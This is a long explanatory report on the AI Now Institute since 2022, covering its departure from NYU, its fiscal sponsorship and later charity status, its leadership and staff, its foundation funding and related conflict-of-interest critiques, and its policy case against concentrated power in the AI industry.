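# The AI Now Institute since 2022: leadership, funding and its case against concentrated industry power

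## How AI Now left New York University, and who runs it

The AI Now Institute is a policy research organisation in New York that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence and argues for stricter rules on the companies that build it. Its reports treat the power of a few technology companies as the central problem with AI. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it at New York University (NYU) in 2017, when Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker led a research group at Google. Both had just joined the faculty of NYU's engineering school. According to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, six of the university's schools backed the centre, which set out to study civil rights, biased data, safety and infrastructure, and labour and automation. The institute has worked outside the university since mid-2022. Amba Kak, a lawyer,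 and Sarah Myers West, a scholar of communication, now lead it.

### Out of the university

Four years after AI Now's launch, three of its senior people joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, announced on 19 November 2021 that Whittaker, Kak and West would join its Office of Policy Planning. At the time, Whittaker was AI Now's faculty director and a research professor at NYU, Kak was its director of global policy, and West was a research scholar. At the FTC, Whittaker became senior adviser on AI to Khan, and Kak and West became senior advisers on AI. With Olivier Sylvain, a law professor from Fordham University, they formed an "informal AI Strategy Group" that worked with the agency's technologists and policy staff. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021)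 said the hires probably meant more regulatory attention to technologies such as facial recognition.

None of the three seems to have resigned from AI Now to join the agency. On the day of the announcement, the institute posted a notice headed "AI Now Team Members on Government Detail". In US government usage, a detail is a temporary loan of staff. *Meredith Whittaker*, a conference biography from her time at the agency, still lists her as faculty director. Kak finished her term in 2022, and West had finished hers by spring 2023. Critics have since faulted the institute for its link to the agency.

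AI Now left NYU while this was going on, or very soon after. Its website says it became independent in "mid-2022" and accepts no corporate money. Preparations had begun a little earlier. In April 2022, the Ford Foundation approved a grant for AI Now's core costs, with a term that began that March. Ford lists the grant under the name of a charity called Aspiration.

Neither side appears to have explained publicly why they parted. AI Now mentions the move together with its refusal of corporate money, but a university centre can refuse corporate money too, so that may not explain the departure. A change of purpose is a somewhat better guess. The Ford Foundation's 2022 grant was for "research on the ethical use and regulation of artificial intelligence technologies". Its next grant, approved in March 2023, was for "diagnosing the harms of unaccountable and concentrated power within the tech industry"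 and for recommending policies. That purpose is very different from the 2017 launch programme, and an organisation that wants to change laws may well prefer to work outside an engineering school. However, the wording changed after the move, so the new purpose could as easily be a result of leaving as a cause.

Whittaker became president of Signal, the encrypted messaging service, in September 2022 and did not return to run AI Now, which lists her as its chief adviser. Crawford is not on the institute's 2025 or 2026 roster.

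### What "independent" meant in law

While it belonged to NYU, AI Now had no legal existence of its own. A university centre's staff are normally employed by the university, which also owns its grants and whose trustees have final authority. To leave, AI Now therefore needed another body that could employ people and accept grants. Some foundations give only to organisations with 501(c)(3) status, the US tax status of a charity. Ashgro's *FAQs* calls setting one up "complex, expensive and time-consuming". Ashgro offers an alternative as a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers money for projects that have no charitable status of their own.

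AI Now's sponsor was Aspiration, which takes on technology, data and digital rights projects. Aspiration runs the projects' payroll, benefits, contracts, grants and bookkeeping, and gives them dedicated bank accounts. Under the sponsorship that another sponsor, Ashgro, generally offers, a project legally becomes part of the sponsor, and its leader becomes the sponsor's employee. Aspiration tailors its terms, so AI Now's contract may have differed in detail, but Aspiration's services suggest much the same arrangement. If so, the institute was independent of a university after 2022 but was not a separate organisation. Kak and West could choose their subjects and staff, but Aspiration's board was legally responsible for their work, and their income and spending were recorded in Aspiration's accounts.

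An institute that becomes its own charity has directors who owe their legal duty to it alone and can appoint or dismiss its executives. It also has to file a public return every year, the Form 990, which lists its income, spending and officers' pay.

AI Now took this last step slowly. The tax authority recognised a body called Ai Now Institute Inc as a public charity in June 2025, according to Holdings' *Ai Now Institute Inc*, a profile on a site that republishes official records. That profile is the only source for the date. In November 2025 the AI Now Institute was still naming Aspiration as its fiscal sponsor. The new corporation may have existed only on paper at that point, while the staff, contracts and grants stayed with Aspiration. The Ford Foundation had opened a further grant record in February 2025 with Aspiration as the recipient and an end date of January 2027, and a commitment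 like that takes time to move. By late November 2026 AI Now had dropped the mention of Aspiration from its website and was describing itself as a 501(c)(3) organisation, so the handover took place at some point in the preceding twelve months.

Holdings has no Form 990 for the new charity. That means little so far, because if AI Now uses a calendar fiscal year, the ordinary extension would let it file for 2025 as late as November 2026, and returns take a while to reach the public databases. AI Now would not have a separate return for the Aspiration years.

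The charity's first board, made public on 27 February 2026, consists of Lucy Suchman, Karen Hao and Veena Dubal. Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, writes about AI and contemporary warfare, and had been AI Now's faculty adviser since early 2024. Hao is the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Dubal is a law professor who studies gig work. The AI Now Institute introduced them as "longstanding advisors and supporters", so the people with the legal duty to supervise Kak and West already supported them before joining the board. New charities commonly recruit their first directors among friends, and these three know the field well.

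### The two directors

Kak and West at first held different titles. When AI Now published its first large report as an independent body in April 2023, the podcast This Machine Kills introduced West as managing director. A press list kept by the institute shows CNN still using that title for her on 14 February 2024, and Kak listed as "Executive Director" at about the same time. On 20 March 2024, the institute announced that the two would "continue to lead the Institute as co-Executive Directors". The change had happened by that day, but it may have come some weeks or months earlier, since journalists are slow to update titles and "continue" suggests an arrangement already in place.

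Kak trained as a lawyer in India and earned two more degrees at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar. According to the AI Now Institute's *Amba Kak*, before joining AI Now she advised India's telecommunications regulator on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, and then worked on global policy at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. She leads the institute's work on diagnosing the problems of AI and concentrated power and turning that diagnosis into policy. Outside the institute, she sits on the board of the Signal Foundation, which keeps her close to Whittaker, and chairs the steering council at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a centre at Georgetown University. She also served on the transition team of Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City, who spoke in October 2026 at an assembly on AI that AI Now co-hosted.

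West's background is in research. She has a doctorate from the University of Southern California's school of communication and journalism, and her forthcoming book, *Tracing Code*, is about the origins of commercial surveillance and the personal data trade. The AI Now Institute's *Sarah Myers West* describes her share of the work as the market incentives and infrastructures that shape what technology does in society. She sits on New York's Financial Innovation Advisory Board and on working groups of the American Association of University Professors and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The two directors' jobs overlap, since both brief legislators and have testified before Congress.

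Kak and West describe coming to the work by different routes. In *The EU AI Act Part 2*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot recorded in January 2024, Kak described her recent career as "unlearning" the lawyer's habit of starting with the law. She argued that law usually reflects interests that are already powerful and rarely disturbs them, but she saw US politics at the time as a chance to use it differently. West had spent about fifteen years working on how technology companies change politics in the places where they operate. She had come to think that lobbying and regulation together produced the surveillance business model from which today's AI grew. She wanted policy to create "meaningful friction", enough to turn AI development towards the public's interests.

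### Staff and fellows

In 2023 short-term fellows did much of the research alongside the directors. Ben Winters was a senior policy fellow, Anna Lenhart studied whether the US drug approval system could be a model for regulating AI, and Jai Vipra was the lead author of a report on computing power. By March 2024 all three had left or were leaving: Winters for the civil rights division of the Justice Department, Lenhart for George Washington University and a secondment to the White House science office, and Vipra for a doctorate at Cornell.

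The notice that reported their departures also named six arrivals. Frederike Kaltheuner came to build up the institute's work in Europe and in international bodies. According to her AI Now profile, she had been the first technology and rights director at Human Rights Watch and the founding director of the European AI and Society Fund, and before that had led work on corporate surveillance at Privacy International. Leevi Saari joined as a fellow on EU policy. Brian Merchant became journalist in residence, covering the business model of the AI boom. Suchman became faculty adviser, Mehtab Khan a visiting policy fellow, and Alix Dunn, who runs the consultancy Computer Says Maybe, an adviser on strategy and operations. Khan and Dunn were no longer on the roster in November 2025.

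By then the roster had 14 names, and a year later it had 21. Ten people appear on both lists and eleven are new. Of the four who dropped off, Suchman had moved to the board, while Ellen Schwartz (operations director), Candace Moix (national security fellow) and Hillary Ronen (adviser on local government) had left. The permanent staff grew less than the totals suggest. The number of advisers, fellows, and scholars or journalists in residence rose from seven to twelve, while the number of people with other titles rose from seven to nine. Titles are a rough guide to who does what, though, since at least one fellow runs a programme.

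The most technical hire is Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist, who was publishing with AI Now by October 2024. She is a safety engineer. Her AI Now Institute profile lists audits of systems ranging from drones to nuclear power plants, for which an engineer has to document why the software will not fail dangerously. She worked at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021, according to the introduction to an interview in the AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*, and led the safety evaluation of Codex, the company's coding tool. Later she directed the AI assurance team at the security firm Trail of Bits. At AI Now she concentrates on military uses of AI and on the safety claims of AI companies. Boyan Milanov, a senior research scientist who joined in the past year, works on some of the same subjects. In September 2026 the AI Now Institute publicised his argument that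 predictions of AI catastrophe lack a scientific basis.

Kate Brennan runs the policy and research programmes. She rose from associate director to senior director between the two rosters. Brennan is a Yale-trained lawyer, and according to her AI Now Institute profile she previously worked in product marketing at Jigsaw, the Google unit that works on disinformation, censorship and online harassment. Three other prominent members have also worked in the industry whose power the institute opposes: Whittaker for a decade at Google, Khlaaf for some months at OpenAI, and Kak at Mozilla. Kak and West have each held a Google Policy Fellowship.

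Alli Finn, AI Now's director of community partnerships, has a background in immigrant and worker organising, including deportation defence, and later ran campaigns at Kairos Fellows, some against data centre expansion. Finn's AI Now profile describes research, teaching and policy support for communities facing harm from AI systems or data centres.

Two of the fellows who joined in February 2026 work on subjects the AI Now Institute had covered little or not at all. Katie Wells, a geographer and co-author of *Disrupting D.C.*, a book on Uber in Washington, leads the work on healthcare. She came to the subject through studying gig work, and her institute profile mentions a widely covered report on apps that hire out nurses by the shift. Aya Ibrahim, the senior economic and national security fellow, came from government. According to the institute's page *Aya Ibrahim*, she led White House work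 on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 statement of principles, and served at the State Department and as economic adviser to Congresswoman Ayanna Pressley. A third fellow, Bóxī Wú, studies the global supply chain for AI.

Kaltheuner has gone from senior lead to adviser, which leaves Saari as the only person whose title mentions Europe. The new posts are mostly about the United States, and some cover local matters such as zoning. Sophie Song holds a fellowship on data centre policy, and in September 2026 the AI Now Institute advertised for a researcher in local policy and land use.

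## Who pays for AI Now, and whether it is independent

Foundations fund the AI Now Institute, which says on its website that it does not "currently" take money from corporate donors, including the technology companies it studies. AI Now bases its claim to independence largely on this policy. It also says that its grants generally support its broad research and policy goals rather than specific projects, and that it lets no funder dictate its subjects or findings.

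AI Now says "currently" because companies used to fund it. InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute*, a profile on a conservative site about advocacy groups, lists Microsoft Research and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, among the former funders, and took its list from AI Now's own website. Neither amount is public, so outsiders cannot tell how much income AI Now gave up. The arrangement was awkward whatever the sum, because a centre for studying the social effects of AI took money from two of the organisations building it, and one of its founders worked at Microsoft.

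### The money on record

AI Now shows its current supporters' logos but not how much they give, so the figures have to come from the foundations' announcements and tax filings. These show a sharp rise in funding in 2026. In February the MacArthur Foundation announced $2 million to help AI Now expand its work on national security and AI. The grant was part of a $10 million round in which only the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics received as much.

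Another $500,000 came from Humanity AI, a joint effort by ten foundations to give the public more say over AI. The founders promised $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation, and Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a pooled fund for them. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) dates the fund's first awards to 12 May. Ten organisations received $500,000 each. The Ford Foundation, which issued the same announcement, said AI Now's grant was for policy research on accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government. Four of the ten founders (Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar Network) also fund AI Now separately, so the pooled money only slightly broadens its donor base.

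Earlier grants were far smaller. While AI Now belonged to NYU, the Ford Foundation gave the university $250,000 in 2017 to establish a civil rights program associate at the institute and $250,000 in 2019 as core support for the institute's policy research program. After AI Now left NYU, Ford first gave $170,000 through Aspiration, the institute's fiscal sponsor. It then gave $575,000 in two instalments as *Core support for AI Now Institute/Cadence Project Committee's research*. In November 2025 it gave another $367,500 directly to the new charity, AI Now Institute Inc, as *General support for research on diagnosing the harms*. The direct grant suggests that the charity was operating by then. Ford's February 2025 record for Aspiration shows $0, perhaps because Ford moved the money to the new charity.

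Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, gave $100,000 in 2023, according to Grantable's *Aspiration*, a profile drawn from tax filings. The profile also lists grants from the Mozilla Foundation and George Soros's Open Society Foundations. For 2024, the Omidyar Network Fund's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* lists $150,000 for AI Now and another $200,000 approved for later payment. The recipients' names in the table of future payments are misaligned by one row, but the address beside the AI Now entry is Aspiration's. The MacArthur Foundation also paid $300,000 in 2025, which it describes in its own *Aspiration* as flexible support.

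| Funder | Grants on record since spring 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| MacArthur Foundation | $300,000 (2025), $2,000,000 (2026) | $2,300,000 |
| Ford Foundation | $170,000 (2022), $300,000 (2023), $275,000 (2024), $367,500 (2025) | $1,112,500 |
| Open Society Foundations | $400,000 (2023), $250,000 (2024) | $650,000 |
| Humanity AI | $500,000 (2026) | $500,000 |
| Omidyar Network Fund | $100,000 (2023), $150,000 (2024), $200,000 (approved for later payment) | $450,000 |
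| Mozilla Foundation | $60,000 and $50,000 (2024) | $110,000 |

These grants add up to about $5.1 million, which is a minimum. Luminate, another organisation the Omidyars founded, is not in the table, although AI Now named it as a supporter in 2023 and 2024. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Now Institute*, a directory entry, lists $1.5 million from Luminate in 2017 and repeats the line, probably by mistake. Grantable shows $756,000 from Luminate to Aspiration in 2021 and 2022 but gives no purpose, so some of it may have been for AI Now.

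AI Now's total income, spending, executive pay, each donor's share and the terms of its grants are not public. The $13.5 million that Grantable counts for Aspiration covers all of that sponsor's projects, so it does not show AI Now's share. The publicly known grants total about $800,000 for 2023 and $785,000 for 2024, a rough minimum for AI Now's income in those years.

The records partly support AI Now's statement about earmarking. Ford's grants since the move are for core or general support, but Mozilla's money paid for two named projects, research on AI business models and a policy tracker, and both of the 2026 grants were for specific subjects. About half of the money in the table has a purpose narrower than AI Now's work as a whole. MacArthur does not seem to have started the national security programme, since Heidy Khlaaf was already publishing with the institute before the foundation's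 first grant for the subject. But $2 million is more than all the visible grants of 2023 and 2024 combined, and a sum that large can change how a small institute spends its time even if no one interferes with its findings.

### The FTC connection

Conservative critics object to the foundations themselves. They argue that a few rich progressive donors fund a cluster of small organisations, whose staff then take the donors' agenda into government. The fullest version of this argument about AI Now is Fox News' 2023 article *Biden admin agency quietly leaned on Soros and other billionaire-backed groups*. Besides Meredith Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, it named Alejandro Calcaño and Varoon Mathur, two more AI Now staff whom the FTC had appointed as advisers. Everyone then on the institute's team page had advised the agency.

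Fox also reported that in August 2022 the FTC widened Kak's and West's job descriptions to include supporting its staff "on cases and enforcement matters". In April 2023, Fox noted, AI Now published a report calling for stricter rules on biometric data, such as face scans, and about a month later the FTC adopted a policy statement on the misuse of such data. The agency credited its advisers from AI Now with helping on policy and messaging in a 2022 report to Congress and at least two web posts in 2023.

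Rosiak (2024) made a similar case, centred on Omidyar, in *A Leftist Billionaire Vowed To ‘Reimagine Capitalism.’*, published by the conservative news outlet the Daily Wire. According to InfluenceWatch's summary, Rosiak argued that AI Now was one of several Omidyar-funded groups that used their influence to place people in the Biden administration's regulatory bodies. The others included the Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project, which both campaign against monopolies.

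The FTC's credits are better evidence of influence than either date, because they show that people from AI Now helped shape the agency's work. But advisers are supposed to do that, and the agency publicly announced the three senior appointments in 2021, so Fox's "quietly" could apply only to the other two. AI Now is just as open about the link and calls the invitation "a significant opportunity for impact". That phrase supports the critics a little, since it suggests that AI Now saw the posts partly as a way to advance its own aims.

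The new job descriptions show that Kak and West were allowed to help with enforcement, but not that they worked on any particular case. Fox News found that the FTC made the same change in the same month for Erik Martin, an adviser who had come from the Omidyar-funded Democracy Fund. It looks as if the FTC was updating its standard wording. But Fox compared only advisers with ties to these donors, so it is hard to be sure.

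The date of the change is more awkward for AI Now than the wording. By August, AI Now was by its own account no longer a university centre lending out academics. It relied on foundation grants and wanted tougher rules for companies that the FTC polices. InfluenceWatch, citing Kak's LinkedIn profile, reports that she began leading AI Now in September 2022, one month after the change. If she or West was planning the institute's programme while helping with enforcement, the FTC should have had a disclosure or recusal on file, but whether it did is not public.

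The biometrics timing is the weakest of Fox's points. The AI Now report is unlikely to have caused the policy statement, because a month is very little time for a federal agency to draft and adopt one. It is more plausible that Kak and West influenced the statement from inside the agency, as Bloomberg Law's prediction about facial recognition suggests, and that the report repeated advice they had already given there. The commissioners may also have been heading that way without them, and the order of events doesn't show which explanation is right.

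None of Fox's evidence shows a donor giving instructions. The Omidyar Network Fund's filing does confirm that the groups share a funder. In 2024 the fund paid the American Economic Liberties Project $350,000 and the Open Markets Institute $300,000. It also paid $325,000 to American Compass, a conservative economic policy group, which fits poorly with the idea of a single left-wing network. Omidyar Network supplied about an eighth of AI Now's visible grants in 2023 and a fifth in 2024. If the directory's $1.5 million figure for Luminate is right, the critics have a better case about the earlier years, because that is more than three times what Omidyar Network is known to have given or promised since.

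AI Now did not respond to Fox's request for comment. The defence in the article came from the American Economic Liberties Project, whose former head, Sarah Miller, had become Lina Khan's chief of staff at the FTC. It praised the agency for hiring people dedicated to its mission, "not former Amazon and Meta lobbyists". A company's former lobbyist may indeed favour a firm that profits directly from lenient treatment, whereas AI Now sells nothing that the FTC regulates. But non-profits have causes to advance and donors to impress, and the American Economic Liberties Project was also defending its own link to the agency.

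### Funders with shares in Anthropic

Two of AI Now's funders, Omidyar Network and the Ford Foundation, have also invested in Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models. Omidyar Network (2024) announced on 1 April that it had bought just under 50,000 Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Ford and the Nathan Cummings Foundation bought shares in the same sale. According to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*, Omidyar Network paid $1.5 million and Ford $5 million. The three purchases made up less than 1% of the $884 million sale and came with no special agreements. Mike Kubzansky, then Omidyar Network's chief executive, said the buyers were "under no illusions" about how much influence they would have.

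These purchases do not break AI Now's rule against corporate donors. Ford and Omidyar Network are not AI companies, and their grants do not become Anthropic's money because they own shares in it. The rule does not cover what a foundation owns, so two of AI Now's funders still become richer when Anthropic's value rises. The charity that pays Omidyar's grants reports its mission-related investments as a single sum in its tax filing, so it is unclear whether the charity or another part of the group holds the shares.

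The shares also probably don't give either funder a reason to steer AI Now. The institute wants tighter rules and less concentration in the industry, which would probably make Anthropic less valuable, so a funder protecting its investment would be unlikely to pay for that advocacy. But some opponents of regulation argue that strict rules protect established developers from newcomers. If they are right, AI Now's advocacy could raise the value of the shares. Gentler treatment of Anthropic than of its rivals would suggest that the shares were influencing the institute's work.

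Daily Caller News Foundation's *The Guardian’s Funding Relationship With Liberal Group Omidyar Raises Conflict Of Interest* reported that the newspaper launched a series with Omidyar Network on AI and work in February 2026 without mentioning the Anthropic shares, then added a note about them. The Guardian said a "strict firewall" separated its funding from its editorial decisions. AI Now makes much the same promise about its research, but its funding statement has no note about the shares. One sentence covering both Omidyar Network and Ford would be enough disclosure.

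### What would settle the dispute

AI Now could answer most of the questions about its funding by publishing its grant agreements, which would show whether any foundation can approve topics, see drafts or stop paying if it dislikes the results. Accounts listing each funder's share would show how heavily the institute depends on MacArthur, which supplied about 45% of the money in the table. The new charity's first tax return may not show this, because US rules let public charities keep donors' names out of the public copy, so AI Now would have to publish the shares itself.

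In a Senate Commerce Committee (2024) letter, Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, asked Khan for the names, duties and written agreements of the FTC's outside advisers. He pointed out that one federal scheme lets non-profits lend staff to an agency while still paying their salaries. Cruz did not mention AI Now, and he asked only about people working at the FTC at the time, after Kak and West had left. The same FTC records for 2021 to 2023 would show who paid Kak and West, which cases they worked on, if any, and whether they had to stand aside from matters in which AI Now had an interest.

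## AI Now's case that industry power is the central problem

During its years at NYU, AI Now mostly studied unfair or faulty AI systems and the public bodies that used them. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers call for more accountability in AI systems*, AI Now's second annual report urged core public agencies to stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot inspect, and to open their systems to public auditing. It also asked companies to test products for bias before release. In 2018 the institute designed an algorithmic impact assessment, which Route Fifty's *Assessing the impact of algorithms* (2018) presented as a practical way for agencies to examine their automated systems. The *AI Now 2018 Report* called for new ways of governing AI companies, including a formal role for rank-and-file employees. A year later West, Whittaker and Crawford published *Discriminating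 Systems: Gender, Race, and Power in AI*, a study of diversity in the industry.

AI Now had long been interested in power, but made it the main focus after leaving the university. By April 2023, Kak and West called "the concentration of economic and political power" in the technology industry the core problem with AI. They still cared about biased and inaccurate systems, but saw them as the visible part of this larger problem. They wrote that their time at the FTC had clarified their plans. ChatGPT came out during their last month there.

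### How AI entrenches a few firms

In *Confronting Tech Power* (2023), AI Now directors Kak and Myers West argue that the same few firms hold three advantages in building and selling large AI models. Developers need data, and the companies that track the most people online have the most of it. They also need computing power, and only a handful of companies own the cloud services and data centres that supply it on the necessary scale. The third advantage is political favour. Washington increasingly treats the big AI companies as national assets in a contest with China, so officials are readier to help them than to restrain them.

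They give the most detail on computing. They cite estimates that Google spent $20 million on computing to train PaLM, one of its language models, and that ChatGPT cost $3 million a month to run, though the second figure is one researcher's rough estimate. Both now look small, since in 2025 Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon expected to spend about $300 billion on data centres and AI infrastructure.

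Start-ups share this dependence. Kak and West call them "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", because they rent servers from the large firms and usually compete to be bought by one of them. Suppliers can also use this dependence against their customers. In March 2023 Microsoft threatened to restrict access to its Bing search data for customers who were developing possible competitors to GPT-4, the OpenAI model in which it had an interest.

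If all this is right, AI strengthens the firms that already own the inputs. Each new product brings them more rent and more data, and makes them more important to the government. Kak and West argue that neither falling costs nor open-source projects would solve this. Costs may fall, but the early leaders would keep their expertise and market experience. Open-source projects may publish their code, but they still need computing power, and some supposedly open models only let outsiders send requests to a company's servers.

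The directors have two further reasons for focusing on the largest firms. Smaller companies copy these firms, as much of the internet copied the advertising business of Google and Facebook. The largest firms' failures also affect organizations that rely on them. An outage at Amazon's cloud service in 2017, for example, took several hospital systems offline.

### The policies that follow

On this view, fixing a biased system leaves the main problem in place. Kak and West therefore want to shift the burden of proof to companies. Journalists, researchers and regulators now have to find the harm after a product is in use. Kak and West would make companies show beforehand that they comply with the law and are not doing harm, much as drug makers do. In a merger, the buyer would have to show that the deal does not damage competition.

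Kak and West also prefer bright-line rules, which forbid a practice outright, to rules that require someone to assess it. Their clearest example is workplace emotion recognition, software that purportedly infers what employees feel. They regard it as pseudoscience, but they would ban it even if tests showed that it worked, because they think employers should not profit from workers' inner states.

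Their third proposal is to join privacy law with competition law. Limiting the data a company may collect protects its users, reduces its advantage over rivals and makes some AI systems impossible to build. Privacy rules written without competition in mind can increase that advantage. The directors' example is Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan to restrict tracking by other companies, which they expected to weaken Google's competitors while Google went on collecting information from its own users. They cited Italy, whose privacy regulator had just banned ChatGPT, as evidence that data law could be applied to AI.

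Legislatures may do none of this, so the AI Now Institute also backs pressure from outside government, above all from organised workers. Kak and West call worker organising one of the most effective ways to change what technology companies do. They think shareholders can help too, and cite the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, an order of nuns that filed proposals asking Microsoft to stop selling facial recognition to governments.

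### Why audits can help the firms they examine

In a 2023 chapter on AI audits, the AI Now Institute argues that a policy built around them can strengthen large companies. An AI audit checks a system for faults such as bias. A company may audit its own system or hire a firm to do it, or outsiders such as journalists may investigate without the company's help.

Audits have no agreed standard, so if the law does not define the harm, whoever runs the audit decides what to measure. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to audit for "systemic risks to fundamental rights", and the consultancy Deloitte has proposed using its own methods to do so. A company can then pass a narrow technical test that does not examine its business model. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, has said she would refuse to audit Facebook because its harms are too diffuse for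 any template.

A rich company can also treat the procedure as a routine expense and use a good result to argue that it needs no stricter rule. Kak and West find this pattern in Washington state, where Microsoft supported a facial recognition law that required audits and consultation while many campaigners wanted to ban police use. The episode shows that a large firm preferred audits to a ban, but not that the audits made Microsoft more powerful. An audit could also be useful even if the company likes it.

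Outside auditors need data controlled by the companies they audit. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of NYU researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. In May 2023, West criticized Senator Chuck Schumer's plans for AI legislation, objecting in remarks quoted by the AI Now Institute that audits leave "under-resourced third parties" to police companies worth billions.

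Both directors accept some kinds of inspection. Their chapter praises both Gender Shades, an independent study of commercial facial analysis systems, and a case in which Australia's competition regulator examined the travel site Trivago's algorithms for a breach of a specific law. But they oppose making audits the main response to harmful AI, which is somewhat at odds with the institute's own work of 2018. By 2025 they had partly returned to that earlier position, and wanted the law to require independent testing at every stage of an AI system's life. Such a requirement would resolve West's complaint only if someone paid for the testers. The institute proposes giving enforcement agencies enough money and technical staff to do much of the oversight themselves.

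### What "Artificial Power" adds

Several start-ups had looked capable of upsetting the market in 2023, but two years later *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) found that the list of leading companies had barely changed and that OpenAI and Anthropic both had backers among the largest firms. Microsoft had supplied OpenAI with cheap computing. In return, as of mid-2025, it took 20% of OpenAI's revenue, while OpenAI spent more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's services. Even CoreWeave, a rival cloud company, depended heavily on Microsoft as a customer.

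The other bottleneck is distribution, or getting a product to its users. Google can put its Gemini model into search, and Microsoft can sell its Copilot assistant to companies that already use its office software. When the Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell the Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. AI Now takes the offer as a sign of how badly start-ups need distribution. In September 2025, the judge declined to order the sale.

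The report also argues that cloud owners benefit both if computing stays scarce, because they control the supply, and if models become more efficient, because their costs fall and cheaper AI attracts more use. As evidence, it cites the stock market's reaction in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled OpenAI's at much lower computing cost. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell nearly 17% in a day, but those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose.

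A collapse in demand would be harder on the large cloud companies. The paper suggests they could move some data centres to ordinary cloud work and let leases lapse, but concedes that buildings designed for AI chips are difficult to reuse. Electricity companies would be worse off, because they are building power plants for customers whose minimum contracts last two years on average, and they may have to recover the money from households. The paper is therefore more convincing about who would bear the losses than about the idea that cloud owners cannot lose.

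AI Now calls the industry a bubble and expects losses. At the time, OpenAI had lost $5 billion and was valued at $300 billion, while Anthropic had burned through $5.6 billion and was valued at $61.5 billion. AI Now's report warns of both the industry's power and its fragility, and calls the moment contradictory. Government support connects the two. Subsidies, public contracts and tax breaks let companies pass part of their risk to taxpayers, and the more the stock market depends on AI, the harder it becomes for a government to let them fail.

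Two stories help the companies win that support, according to the report. One is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks, is close and will solve the hardest problems. If so, almost any present harm looks acceptable. The report cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed worries about AI's energy use by arguing that AI had the best chance of solving climate change. The report argues that warnings of human extinction have a similar effect, because they also portray the technology as all-powerful and draw attention away from present harms.

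The other story is the race with China. Brennan and her co-authors write that industry invoked it in 2022 to oppose a federal privacy law and a package of antitrust bills, and that it is now used to justify subsidies as well as lighter regulation. They admit that it can hurt companies too. The rivalry led to export controls that closed a large market to Nvidia.

Most people first encounter AI as a chatbot they choose to use, but AI Now says organisations more often use it on people who have no choice, to screen tenants, set wages or decide who gets a public benefit. US immigration officers, for example, set the terms of a person's electronic monitoring using a "hurricane score" that predicts how likely that person is to abscond. The person usually cannot see or contest the score. This part of the case does not depend on an AI investment bubble or on who owns the cloud infrastructure, because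 a small vendor's software can do the same damage.

### A strategy for unions and towns

AI Now addressed its first landscape report to regulators it considered "primed for action". By June 2025 Donald Trump had fired the FTC's Democratic commissioners and cut staff at the agencies AI Now had been relying on. Brennan and colleagues now looked to unions, local campaigns and state legislatures, and advised them to make AI "a fight about power, not progress".

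The new report still proposes a long list of laws. These would forbid companies from using surveillance data to set prices or wages, and insurers from using AI to deny health claims. Its competition proposals go further than anything on that list. They would bar cloud companies from selling foundation models, the large general models on which other products run, and chip designers from investing in AI developers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would have to choose between renting out computers and building the models that run on them.

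The main example for labour is National Nurses United, a US nurses' union. Andrea Dehlendorf, a senior fellow at AI Now, describes how the union surveyed its members in 2024 and concluded that AI was undermining nurses' judgement and endangering patients. It then drew up a bill of rights for nurses and patients and took its demands into contract talks. The University of Southern California's hospitals in Los Angeles promised not to replace nurses with AI. Nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large health provider, halted the introduction of software that estimated how ill patients were and how many nurses a ward needed. They said both estimates were too low.

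These are real concessions, though the account comes from the union's side. Dehlendorf also writes that Kaiser set up a committee to oversee how it implemented the system, so the halt may have been a pause. The nurses won a say in how their employers use AI, but they did not weaken any cloud company. The case is therefore a better guide to limiting a use of AI than to breaking up a concentrated industry. Dehlendorf recognises this gap and wants labour to change the technology sector itself, but notes that very few of its workers belong to a union.

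### Preemption in Congress

AI Now's most prominent chance to make this argument came in May 2025. House Republicans had added a clause to a budget bill that would stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Branch and Beller (2025) reported in *Buried in Congress's Budget Bill is a Push to Halt AI Oversight* that the Energy and Commerce Committee had approved the clause along party lines. Kak testified against the clause before one of the committee's subcommittees on 21 May. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* lists the other witnesses, who came from the US Chamber of Commerce, a venture capital firm and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

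The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-ED Amba Kak Testifies Before the House Committee* (2025) summarises Kak's case in three points: large companies had rigged the AI market, states were acting where Congress would not, and workers faced the greatest risks. The first point became the theme of a chapter in *Artificial Power* two weeks later. Supporters of the ban replied that ordinary consumer protection law would still apply. According to Privacy Daily's *House Republican AI Moratorium Doesn't Block Consumer Protection Claims* (2025), Kak answered that such laws cannot deal with every harm specific to AI. She described a growing list of privacy risks and cited the FTC's settlement with Amazon over children's Alexa voice recordings, which the company had kept to improve its AI.

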